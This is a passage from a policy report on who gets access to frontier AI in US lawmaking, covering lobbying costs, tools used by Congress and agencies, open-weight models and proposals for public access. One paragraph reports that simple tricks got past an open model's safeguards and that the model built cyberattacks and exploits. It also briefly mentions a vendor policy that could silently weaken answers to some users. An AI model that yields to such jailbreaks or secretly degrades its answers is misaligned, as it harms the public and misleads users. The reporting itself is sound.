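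Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than ever before. These two companies would be the first to know if a strong model could replace lobbyists, yet they are paying for more human lobbying. Their models may well make those lobbyists more productive, but the companies evidently still need people who can get a meeting. Any organisation with enough money can hire such people without permission from whoever controls access to frontier AI.

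### What it costs to follow 1,000 bills

A worked example can separate the effect of money from the effect of access. Suppose an organisation wants to follow 1,000 bills in a legislative session, and 100 of them need a memo and a letter. Staff cost $75 an hour. Without AI, they take half an hour to read and sort each bill and eight hours to prepare each memo and letter, or 1,300 hours in all.

With a public model, the organisation uses 20 million tokens for reading, reasoning and drafting. At Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million, that costs $800. The true figure would probably be lower, since providers usually charge less for input than for output. Staff spend three minutes checking each sorting decision and two hours correcting each response, a total of 250 hours.

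The restricted model in the example costs $125 per million tokens, the price of Mythos Preview's output in April 2026. It makes fewer mistakes, so checking takes a fifth less time. That improvement and all the hours are assumptions.

| Method | Staff time | Model | Total | Cost per bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | $97,500 | $0 | $97,500 | $97.50 |
| Public model, checked by staff | $18,750 | $800 | $19,550 | $19.55 |
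| Restricted model, checked by staff | $15,000 | $2,500 | $17,500 | $17.50 |

Moving from staff alone to a public model saves about $78,000, and moving from the public model to the restricted one saves about $2,000 more. The second saving would be less than $4,000 even if the restricted model cost the same per token as the public one.

A tenants' group with $10,000 to spend can follow about 100 bills with staff alone, about 510 with the public model and about 570 with the restricted one. The public model provides most of the gain, and a bigger budget would help the group far more than a place in a trusted-partner programme. If volunteers did the checking, the group would need only $800, but the volunteers would have to put in 250 hours. The group would also need a provider whose terms allow lobbying, and OpenAI's do not.

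$20,000 means little to a large trade association, which is more worried about missing a clause that would cost its members, say, $10 million. If the public model and the staff together miss such a clause four times in 100, and the restricted model and the staff miss it twice, then access to the restricted model is worth $200,000 to the association. It would gladly pay that, but the gatekeeper can refuse access whatever the association offers.

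Even then, the association can have people read all 1,000 bills as well for less than $100,000, and they may catch what the public model missed. This doesn't work when time is short, as in the last days of a negotiation. So access matters most when the stakes are high, the deadline is close and the restricted model is clearly better at reading law. The last condition is the least certain, and probably only a developer's unreleased next version would meet it.

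The example also leaves out the time needed to read the letters. If 500 organisations each used a cheap model to respond to 100 bills, a legislature would receive 50,000 letters. At ten minutes per letter, reading them would take more than 8,000 hours, or about a year's work for four full-time employees. Unless legislators' offices use AI to read the letters, they will have to ignore most of them, and those they do read will probably come from people they already know.

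## Which AI tools legislatures themselves can use

Lobbyists get less of an advantage from AI if the legislators they lobby have equally good AI. Both houses of the US Congress now let staff use the main public chatbots, so staff and lobbyists can use the same models for everyday research. Executive agencies have access to more, including AI agents and some models that nobody else can use yet.

| | House | Senate | Executive agencies |
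|---|---|---|---|
| Approved chatbots | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini | Varies by agency |
| Price | The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences; some offices pay for other tools | Copilot is free to staff, with one free licence for ChatGPT or Gemini | $1 or less per agency at first; now discounts of 40% to 50% on ChatGPT and Claude |
| AI agents | None formally approved by spring 2026 | None formally approved by spring 2026 | Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 in about five weeks |
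| Unreleased models | Briefings and a demonstration | Briefings | Up to 30 days' use before release, under the June order |

### Rules in the House and Senate

The House banned Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and later reversed the ban, as Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported. In March 2026 the Senate's administrative office approved three chatbots for use with official Senate data. Its 2023 approvals had covered only testing and non-sensitive material, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The Senate still doesn't approve Claude, so staff from the two chambers working on the same bill may have different tools, as a trainer of congressional staff pointed out in a discussion published by the think tank AEI.

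House staff may not give a chatbot constituents' personal information, make deepfakes, or let AI decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. AI may therefore draft a bill as long as a person finalises it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, found nobody who knew of a staffer being punished for breaking these rules, and most of the staff interviewed didn't know what the rules were. One aide loaded years of text messages and contacts into a personal Claude account to keep track of reporters. Another broke no House rule by pasting a chatbot's answer into the public record of a defence bill, including the time stamp and the words "Claude responded".

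The Senate's version of Copilot can use only what a user puts into the prompt and can't search email or shared folders, according to the memo in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. This protects confidential files but requires staff to already know which documents matter.

Outsiders have trouble finding out how much Congress uses these AI tools. By August 2026, staff were using about half of the House's Copilot licences. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* found 19 House offices that had paid for ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium subscription. POPVOX, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, searched Senate spending data and found no payments to the main AI companies, but cautioned that this doesn't prove the Senate isn't using their tools. Neither chamber publishes a list of approved products.

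### What executive agencies get

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, agreed on very low prices with the leading AI companies. ChatGPT cost $1 per agency and Gemini $0.47. Anthropic also charged $1 for Claude, and its offer covered Congress and the courts, according to Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026). Senate staff could not have made much use of it, because the Senate hadn't approved Claude.

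These deals ran out in autumn 2026. Since October the government has paid for ChatGPT based on usage, at half the normal price. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported a 40% discount on Claude, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that Google extended its deal in November. The new OpenAI deal is open to Congress and to state and local governments, according to *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the GSA's documents.

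Price probably never put Congress at much of a disadvantage. In the earlier example of an organisation following 1,000 bills, a 40% discount on the public model would have saved $320, which is little compared with the cost of staff.

Agents may matter more. Pentagon employees built 103,000 agents with Google's Gemini in spring 2026 for unclassified work such as drafting reports and reviewing strategy documents. Wilson's *Keeping Pace* reports that no parliament had formally approved agents for internal use at that point, although lobbyists were already using them to follow legislation and contact offices. The Pentagon figure doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did, and staff may have abandoned many of them within days. Even so, an agency that lets its staff experiment will find out sooner what agents are good for.

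Congress has occasionally had better access to AI tools than the executive branch. President Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's technology gave agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The order didn't apply to the House, because Congress chooses its own tools, so House staff could keep using Claude while staff at agencies that complied lost a leading model. Some officials got around the ban, and by mid-April a Commerce Department unit was testing Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a Politico story relayed in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026).

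### Early access to new models

No public report describes a legislature, a committee or a legislative research service with anything like the executive's 30-day preview of new models.

Congress got briefings. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), and OpenAI briefed several other House and Senate committees the same week. In May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to Homeland Security Committee members. A demonstration is much less useful than access, since the company chooses what to show and a committee can't try the model on its own work. That spring, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament.

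US lawmakers seem to have been more concerned about the executive branch's access than their own. Those at the May briefing asked whether agencies were using Mythos. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that same week that it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to get advanced models early, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Congress had its own reason to want Mythos, because hackers often target its computers. But as far as Wilson's organisation knew, the executive branch was in Project Glasswing and Congress was not. Congress's security staff could presumably now apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programme, but that would not help its lawyers or budget analysts.

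Congress's own approval process also delays its access to AI tools. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that approval of a new tool often takes more than a year and that some applications never get an answer. Every product goes through the same security review, whatever the risk. Wilson has an interest in the matter, since POPVOX trains congressional staff and was asking for more spending on training as well as faster reviews. But if the delays are close to that long, the House's review holds up an office waiting for a new kind of tool far longer than a 30-day preview does. New versions of a chatbot that the House has already approved may arrive sooner.

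The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members, isn't ahead either. Its parent body, the Library of Congress, asked in March 2026 for $5.4 million to build an AI platform. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) quotes the acting librarian, Robert Newlen, as warning, "We will be left behind, as will Congress." The research service has tested AI on bill summaries for years and still has thousands of bills to summarise. Wilson blames its insistence on never making an error, a standard no AI system can meet. The caution is understandable, though, because members of both parties rely on the service's reports, and one invented citation would give either side a reason to dismiss them.

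### State legislators and a city council in Brazil

AI probably helps most where legislators have the fewest staff. South Dakota has about 60 people to help its whole legislature with research and drafting. Kent Roe, a part-time legislator there, uses Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to improve draft bills and look for similar laws in other states. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of state legislative staff had used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% the year before.

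Nick Hoheisel, a Republican legislator in Kansas, told the magazine that research that used to take him hours now takes minutes. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont, uses AI to check lobbyists' claims while they testify. "I've actually caught lobbyists in lies," she said. If this is common, it is a gain, because a false claim does the most harm when nobody in the room can challenge it. But these are legislators' own accounts, and no study has measured whether AI improved their decisions or changed a vote.

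Hoheisel also found that chatbots invent things most often when he asks about case law. This is dangerous, since a legislator may ask about court rulings precisely because no lawyer is available. Roe sometimes runs the same prompt ten or a hundred times and compares the answers, which catches random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time. He also likes to have Grok give bills a "constitutional stress test", and a colleague told him at a hearing that he "probably should have" run his own tax bill through one, according to the Brookings Register's *South Dakota lawmakers’ use of AI brings excitement, worries*. Such a test carries no weight in court, so the legislature's lawyers still have to check the bill.

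In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed a law written entirely by ChatGPT. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for a proposal to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters, the Associated Press reported. He gave the unedited text to his 35 colleagues and told them who had drafted it only after it became law. Rosário thought the council would have refused to vote on it if he had told them earlier. The council's president first called this a dangerous precedent, then decided that such drafting was going to be a trend. Rosário didn't need early access or a model that would count as frontier today, but the law was also very simple.

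### Whether broad access narrows the gap with lobbyists

In 2024 lobbyists had AI tools that congressional staff mostly lacked. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) quoted an advertisement for software that could search the annual defence bill, more than 2,500 pages long, for everything relevant to each of a lobbyist's clients. A House aide can now ask a chatbot to do much the same thing. Colin Raby, an AI specialist who used to work for a House member, told the Washington Examiner that nobody in the office had a ChatGPT account when he arrived, but about two-thirds of the staff later used one daily.

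Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that offices need lobbyists less if AI saves their staff time. Sydney Broome, the only press secretary in one House office, told the Washington Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week, which is 8% to 10% of a 40-hour week. Congress would gain more if policy staff saved as much time and spent it on subjects that lobbyists currently research for them.

Lobbyists' use of AI can also take up the time that legislators save by using it. Requests to the office that drafts bills for the House were 72% higher in 2025 than in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’: AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress*. It cites a Politico story in which one anonymous congressional staffer complained that outside groups send in bills written by Claude or ChatGPT, and that fixing them takes longer than starting again. Nobody has shown how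 much of the increase is due to AI. But if the office has the same number of lawyers, more requests will delay everyone's bills, including those from members who have no lobbyist to help them.

Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild the in-house technology think tank it lost in 1995 and hire experts to staff it. Experts would be particularly useful on AI regulation, because a staffer who asks a chatbot whether a safety rule is workable is relying on a product of the industry the rule would cover.

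### Dependence on a few vendors

This last problem is the main argument against relying heavily on commercial AI. Congress regulates Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff now use these companies' products to write speeches, amendments and hearing questions. The companies could gain from this in several ways, but the evidence for these is uneven.

Legislative staff who use AI tools can expose sensitive data to the vendor. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, a staffer who used one of its strongest models to prepare questions for a hearing on Anthropic might leave those questions with the company. The Senate's terms for Copilot are safer because Senate data stays in Microsoft's secure government cloud. Personal accounts are riskier because no agreement between Congress and the vendor covers them. There is no public evidence that a vendor has read congressional prompts for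 political advantage.

The influence of default settings is better documented. The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise a party, a politician or a political group. The setting applies to both parties, but it probably inconveniences the minority more, because criticising the people in power is a large part of the opposition's job. Staff can switch to another approved chatbot, so this is a small problem today. It would be serious if the House had only Copilot, or if the model weakened its arguments instead of refusing. Staff might not notice a subtle slant, such as the neglect of unions' concerns in AI-written comments on regulations. The vendors also help train users. Microsoft provides the House's Copilot training, and OpenAI's deal with the GSA includes an "academy" for government staff.

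A vendor could also raise its price once an institution depended on it. The GSA deals look a little like this, since agencies that paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT now pay for everything they use. But the new discounts are large, and the OpenAI deal has no minimum purchase. Congress can also threaten to switch vendors because several comparable models are approved, though that threat weakens once offices have built their files and routines around one product. To avoid this lock-in, Wilson wants support agencies to test at least two platforms before choosing.

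Wilson also advises against having contractors build custom models for Congress, because the models would be out of date before staff could use them. Custom models would give Congress more control over data and defaults, but if she is right about the delays, staff would be using older models than the lobbyists they deal with.

### If the executive has stronger AI than the legislature

Some people inside the House worry most about competition from the executive. One told the Washington Post that Congress can't oversee the executive effectively if it doesn't keep pace with how the executive works. No public evidence shows an administration using an unreleased model against Congress, so what follows is mostly inference.

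A White House could use its own AI model to draft hundreds of pages of changes, with every cross-reference worked out, and propose them on the last night of a negotiation. Congressional staff would then have a few hours to find the clause that mattered. A public model can read the text in that time. The White House would keep an advantage only if its model could hide an effect that the public model would miss, and nobody has tested this on real legislation.

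Oversight disputes depend more on access to information than on the quality of either side's AI. An agency could use AI agents to sort its records, prepare witnesses and predict a committee's questions. The committee can use a chatbot too, and at least one House subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses and write questions. But if the agency refuses to hand over a memo, the committee still needs a subpoena to learn what is in it.

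A gap between the president's AI tools and Congress's may matter most in budget analysis. Suppose the president's budget office had agents that could design 500 versions of a cut to health spending and estimate the score each would get from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which calculates what bills would cost. The president could then send Congress the version that looked cheapest under the CBO's methods, even if another version would actually cost less. The CBO would have to check only that one proposal, which is easier than finding it among 500, and Congress's budget process would still rely on the CBO's figure. But the CBO would need analysts and tools good enough to see how the proposal exploited its methods. Wilson asked for $250,000 for the CBO to try out AI tools, the largest share for any agency in her proposed fund.

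The executive can also affect which tools Congress has. If Congress buys ChatGPT through the GSA's deal, it depends on a contract that an executive agency negotiated. Under that deal, OpenAI must report usage and savings to the GSA. Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't specify whether the reports would cover congressional offices. The reports would probably contain usage totals rather than prompts, but even totals could show which committee had suddenly become busy.

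The Commerce Department's letter in June 2026 led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for everyone, including any congressional staff who were using it. Congress had no vote on the department's decision. House members wrote to the administration that month to demand an explanation.

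## Open-weight models and publicly funded AI as alternatives

When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, all its customers lost access to it at once. A group running an open-weight model could have kept using it, because neither the developer nor a government can switch off a copy that someone has downloaded.

Users of open-weight models don't have to own the hardware, because any hosting company with enough chips can run the same weights. A tenants' union that loses its account with one host can get an identical model from another. When China's Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, six inference platforms outside China supported it on the first day, according to 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*.

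A group that every leading developer turned away would therefore lose only the difference between the best open model and the frontier.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open models trail closed ones. He took each open model's score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, then looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, had 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323.

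The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in October, using an index that combines several tests. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160, which is between the scores of GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

| Ability | Open model | Closed models with similar scores | Lag |
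|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| General | Amazon Ergo (American) | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models fall further behind between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open-weight model had replaced it.

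Neither comparison counts models that only a developer's own staff can use. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, while Epoch includes the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic's employees had their first model of that class roughly three months before the public did. If that lead is typical, a developer's own policy team is about six months ahead of a group that relies on Kimi.

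Open models may also lag by more than three months on the kind of work lobbyists do. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public questions, deliberately or not.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are just as uneven. It nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work, scoring 65.7% against 66.4%. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) reports that it scored 31.5% on rebuilding whole programs, against 65.0% for a commercial model. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it came first among open models and 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users. Epoch also tried six models on tasks from its own office, such as short research reports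 and data tools, which are fairly close to policy work. The open-weight models struggled even when the task was well defined.

If open-weight models trailed frontier models by three months, the lag would be longer than the comment period on most proposed US rules, but much shorter than the two years a bill might take to pass. By the final vote on such a bill, anyone could probably download a better model than the one a group with privileged access had used for its first draft.

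### What it costs to run one

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even a compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which is the same size. 快刀青衣 (2026) estimates in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* that this hardware costs more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million.

A much smaller installation can work if few people use it. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the Belgian research centre imec, describes running Kimi K3 on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The server handled 16 coding sessions at once, each about eight times slower than with Anthropic's coding tool. Kimi K3 solved 86.4% of the test tasks, compared with 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, though the tasks may have been in Kimi's training data. A parliament or a national union federation could afford such a server, but a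 neighbourhood tenants' group could not. The smaller model that imec ran on a single chip solved only about a third of the tasks.

Most groups would therefore rent access to a hosted model. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so the 20 million tokens in the earlier example of following 1,000 bills would cost $200, compared with $800 for Fable 5.2. However, a group that buys from Moonshot still depends on a developer for access, and sends its plans to a company in China. Using an independent host avoids both problems, but the host can have its own usage policy. Moonshot also keeps some legal control over the largest hosts, because Kimi K3's licence sets extra conditions for model services above a certain revenue or number of users.

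A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computer has access that nobody can take away. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from a year earlier or less. If that still holds, the group can run a model roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of the two agents in Anthropic's office market. The group also keeps its strategy papers off a provider's servers.

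### Dependence on Chinese developers

The best open models come from companies that answer to the Chinese government. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and tests have found effects on the models' answers. In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with. The department also promotes American AI abroad, so it had an interest in the result. The models CAISI tested are also older than Kimi K3.

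A model's slant on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square probably does little harm to a letter about a rent bill, but it could matter a great deal in a fight over chip exports, foreign investment or Chinese AI itself. Open weights at least let outsiders correct a slant. In February 2025, for example, the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Customers of a closed model have fewer ways to fix a slant such as the neglect of unions' arguments in AI-written comments on regulations.

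American law could also cut off these models. The framework that the White House finished in August leaves open models alone once their developers have released them, but it doesn't settle what happens to Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* lists options that officials have considered:

- an executive order under which American companies could host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for breaches
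- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off US access without a licence
- restrictions based on supply-chain risk
- an official warning against using Chinese models

So far the administration has not banned them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI. Officials still complain that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones.

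A rule against hosting would hurt small groups most, because they depend on hosts. They would have to fall back on Ergo, which would roughly double their lag, from three months to six. A large company could keep running Kimi on its own servers unless the rule also banned use. If Chinese developers do learn much from closed American models, as the officials complain, then a company that restricts access to its model also slows the development of the open models that people would use instead. How much Chinese developers learn this way is unclear.

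American industry mostly wants open weights to stay legal. By 28 July, 133 organisations had signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights too early. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both earn money when other companies run models, were among the first to sign. OpenAI and Google signed later, although they keep their best models closed, and Anthropic did not sign. The OpenAI and Google signatures are some evidence against the idea that gatekeepers always use their influence to shut others out.

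### A release that nobody can undo

The property that protects users from gatekeepers also protects criminals, since nobody can recall a dangerous model or keep its safeguards in place.

GLM-5.3 made the misuse of open-weight models a practical problem. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, an ability the company had first seen in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in these findings, but Epoch found something similar. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at about $1,000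 each. The danger may extend to biology. GLM's previous version refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

One reply, which Uren (2026) made in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is that nobody can restrict such hacking skills to friendly users any longer, and that organisations should prepare for attacks. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. Uren's argument is a good one against restricting a closed model that is no better than one already available for download, but it doesn't justify publishing the next, stronger model. It also works better for software, which people can patch, than for biological weapons.

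Another reply is that developers can remove dangerous skills before publishing a model's weights. Moonshot took cybersecurity material out of the later training of K3.1 Pro. The model's score on the company's own test of writing cyberattacks fell from 90.5% to 81.0%, so most of the skill remained. That fits Anthropic's explanation that Mythos could hack because it was generally good at coding and reasoning.

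For lawmaking, delaying the release of open weights would probably work better than banning it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that open models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If developers waited a few more months before publishing weights, defenders would have more time to fix vulnerabilities, and a group spending two years on a bill would lose very little. But Chinese companies, which compete by releasing early, would have to agree to wait.

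### Public computers and public models

Governments could reduce their dependence on both American gatekeepers and Chinese developers by funding their own AI. Of the four projects often mentioned, only one has released a model to the public.

| Project | Money | What it provides | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | $2.6 billion over six years in the 2023 proposal; the pilot has had far less | Computing time, data and credits for commercial models | US researchers and teachers |
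| CalCompute (California) | None in the law that created it | A plan for a public computing cluster | Not yet decided |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Public research funds and a shared supercomputer that cost about 100 million francs | An open model with up to 70 billion parameters | Anyone |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | A €20 billion fund in the 2025 plan, which the EU has since enlarged | About 100,000 advanced chips per site | Mainly companies and researchers |

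The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with help from other government agencies and donations from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives computing time or credits to researchers whose project applications succeed. A political scientist could use it to study whether AI-written letters sway legislators, but a tenants' union couldn't use it to write letters to them, because the resource is for science. OpenAI and Anthropic also still set the terms for using their models, even when they donate the credits.

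CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster in California, might serve a wider public. The state created it in September 2025 through SB 53, a law on frontier AI. Under the law, a group of experts is to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and recommend how to choose users and projects in a report due by 1 January 2027. The law's stated aim is research and innovation that benefit the public, so a civic group that wanted help reading bills would qualify only if the designers interpreted that aim broadly. The work also depends on later funding from the legislature.

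Switzerland went furthest towards a public alternative. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 for anyone to download or adapt. Mozilla notes that the Swiss published the data and training code as well as the weights, whereas none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This openness is valuable in politics because a party that distrusts the model can check what it was trained on. But the 2025 version of Apertus has about a fortieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was closer in quality to Meta's open models of 2024 than to the best closed models of its own time, so a lobbyist who wanted the best model would pick another.

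Each of the EU's gigafactories should have enough chips to train very large models, but the EU presents them mainly as a way for European companies and researchers to compete. They could also run open models for the public. At imec's rate of 16 sessions for every eight chips, a site with 100,000 comparable chips could run about 200,000 demanding Kimi K3 sessions at once. A parliament, a library network or a group of charities would need a tiny share of that. Running an open model for citizens would also cost much less than training a new one, and would give the public a far stronger model than Apertus. However, an opposition group might hesitate to draft its campaign on a computer run by the government.

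Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* calls for a research commons, an institution shared by universities, companies and government that would give independent scientists frontier-scale computing and top models. He objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy, reversed after criticism, that could silently weaken answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which build products on other people's AI research, so they would benefit if more of that research were open.

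He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. Its main political value would be indirect. Independent researchers with good access could measure how far ahead the restricted models are and whether a popular model slants its answers about bills. They could also publish models for others to use, though a commons open only to scientists would not itself help anyone write to a legislator.

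### Proposals to guarantee everyone some AI

In *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's head of policy, called for a "Right to AI". He wanted free and widely available AI tools that are useful, AI lessons in schools, and the freedom to move one's data between providers. But he said the right would not include "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems".

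OpenAI already gives most of its users a free version, so it would meet much of this standard without changing anything. Lehane's other requests, such as faster planning for data centres and government contracts for newer AI companies, would bring OpenAI business. He also wants large platforms stopped from favouring their own assistants, which would bring OpenAI business too but would also help its smaller rivals, as the WhatsApp case showed. Because the right doesn't cover frontier models, it wouldn't limit OpenAI's control over who gets its best model.

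Kevin Frazier, a law professor who co-wrote the defence of the government's 90-day review, makes a more demanding proposal, which is to give every American a monthly allowance of AI tokens. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), he warns of a society where justice, opportunity and self-government go to whoever has the largest AI budget. He compares AI to electricity and broadband, which reached rural Americans late because of what he considers poor policy. The Treasury would buy the tokens in bulk, and people could spend them with any certified provider. The money would come from a charge on large AI developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet access.

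He gives no size for the allowance. Roughly calculated, five dollars a month for 270 million adults would cost about $16 billion a year, around twice the Universal Service Fund's current total spending. At Fable 5.2's price, five dollars buys 125,000 output tokens, or at most nine 10,000-word briefings. That would be generous for someone who follows one bill but of little use to someone who wants to run an agent for days.

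Frazier does not sell AI. His scheme would bring the certified providers millions of paying customers, though the largest providers might have to fund part of it. He prefers it to Sam Altman's idea of giving every citizen a share of OpenAI's future GPT-7, because that would make everyone depend on one company. He also rejects an auction proposed by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, because it would not guarantee anything to anyone.

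Letting people choose a provider is the most useful part of Frazier's plan, because a person refused by one company could spend the same tokens at another. But whoever certified the providers would gain some control over access, and could leave out hosts of Chinese models or a company the administration disliked. Providers' terms of use would also still apply, so someone who spent tokens at OpenAI would face its ban on lobbying unless Congress required certified providers to allow political use.

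### When an adequate model is enough

For much of what citizens do in politics, it doesn't matter how good the other side's AI is. A tenant may want to know what a rent bill would do, when the hearing is and how to write a clear statement, and needs a model that gets those things right. Today's open models and free chatbots can do most of this, with some checking. Frazier cites a study in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time. A tenant who has never been able to pay a lawyer gains a great deal from a model of that quality, even if the landlord has a better one.

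When opposing groups contest a single clause, the relative quality of their models matters. If the landlords' model finds an exception that the tenants' model misses, the tenants are at a disadvantage even if their model was good enough last year. The experiments on persuasion suggest that a smaller model can be nearly as convincing as a larger one, but drafting and legal analysis may depend more on general ability.

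According to Mozilla's figures, open and closed models can both do software tasks that take a skilled person up to eight hours. Only closed models can do tasks of eight to twelve hours, and open models catch up about four months later. In the 1,000-bill example, a memo and a letter took staff eight hours, so an open model should just be able to do that work. Tracing how 300 pages of last-minute changes affect existing law takes longer, so a tenants' group using an open model would probably get worse results. This comparison is rough, because software tasks are an imperfect guide to legal ones.

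US courts have long accepted a similar compromise in criminal cases. The Constitution guarantees a poor defendant a lawyer, but not one as good as a rich defendant could hire. The guarantee protects defendants from the worst outcomes, though money can still affect the result. Guaranteed access to AI would probably help a tenants' group follow a bill and make its case, without making the group equal to landlords in the final hours of drafting.

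The guaranteed model also has to improve as the best models do. A free model that was adequate in 2025 could put its users at a disadvantage in 2027 if legislators' offices and opposing groups were using agents that work for days. Setting a maximum lag, such as six months behind the best public model, would avoid this. Kimi K3.1 Pro would currently meet that standard with about three months to spare, and Ergo with a few days.

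## Proposed rules for those who control access

Open-weight models give people a fallback, but companies and the US government still decide who gets the newest models first. Several proposals would limit that power or make companies and the government disclose how they use it. Most of the proposals are motivated by concern about disasters or abuse of presidential power, so any benefit to lawmaking would be a side effect.

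### Two bills on emergency restrictions

The Center for American Progress says that whichever law officials use to restrict models temporarily, their power should be subject to disclosure and court review, and perhaps a congressional override. These limits would make it harder for a government to choose in secret who gets the strongest AI.

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would do part of this. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July.

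| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
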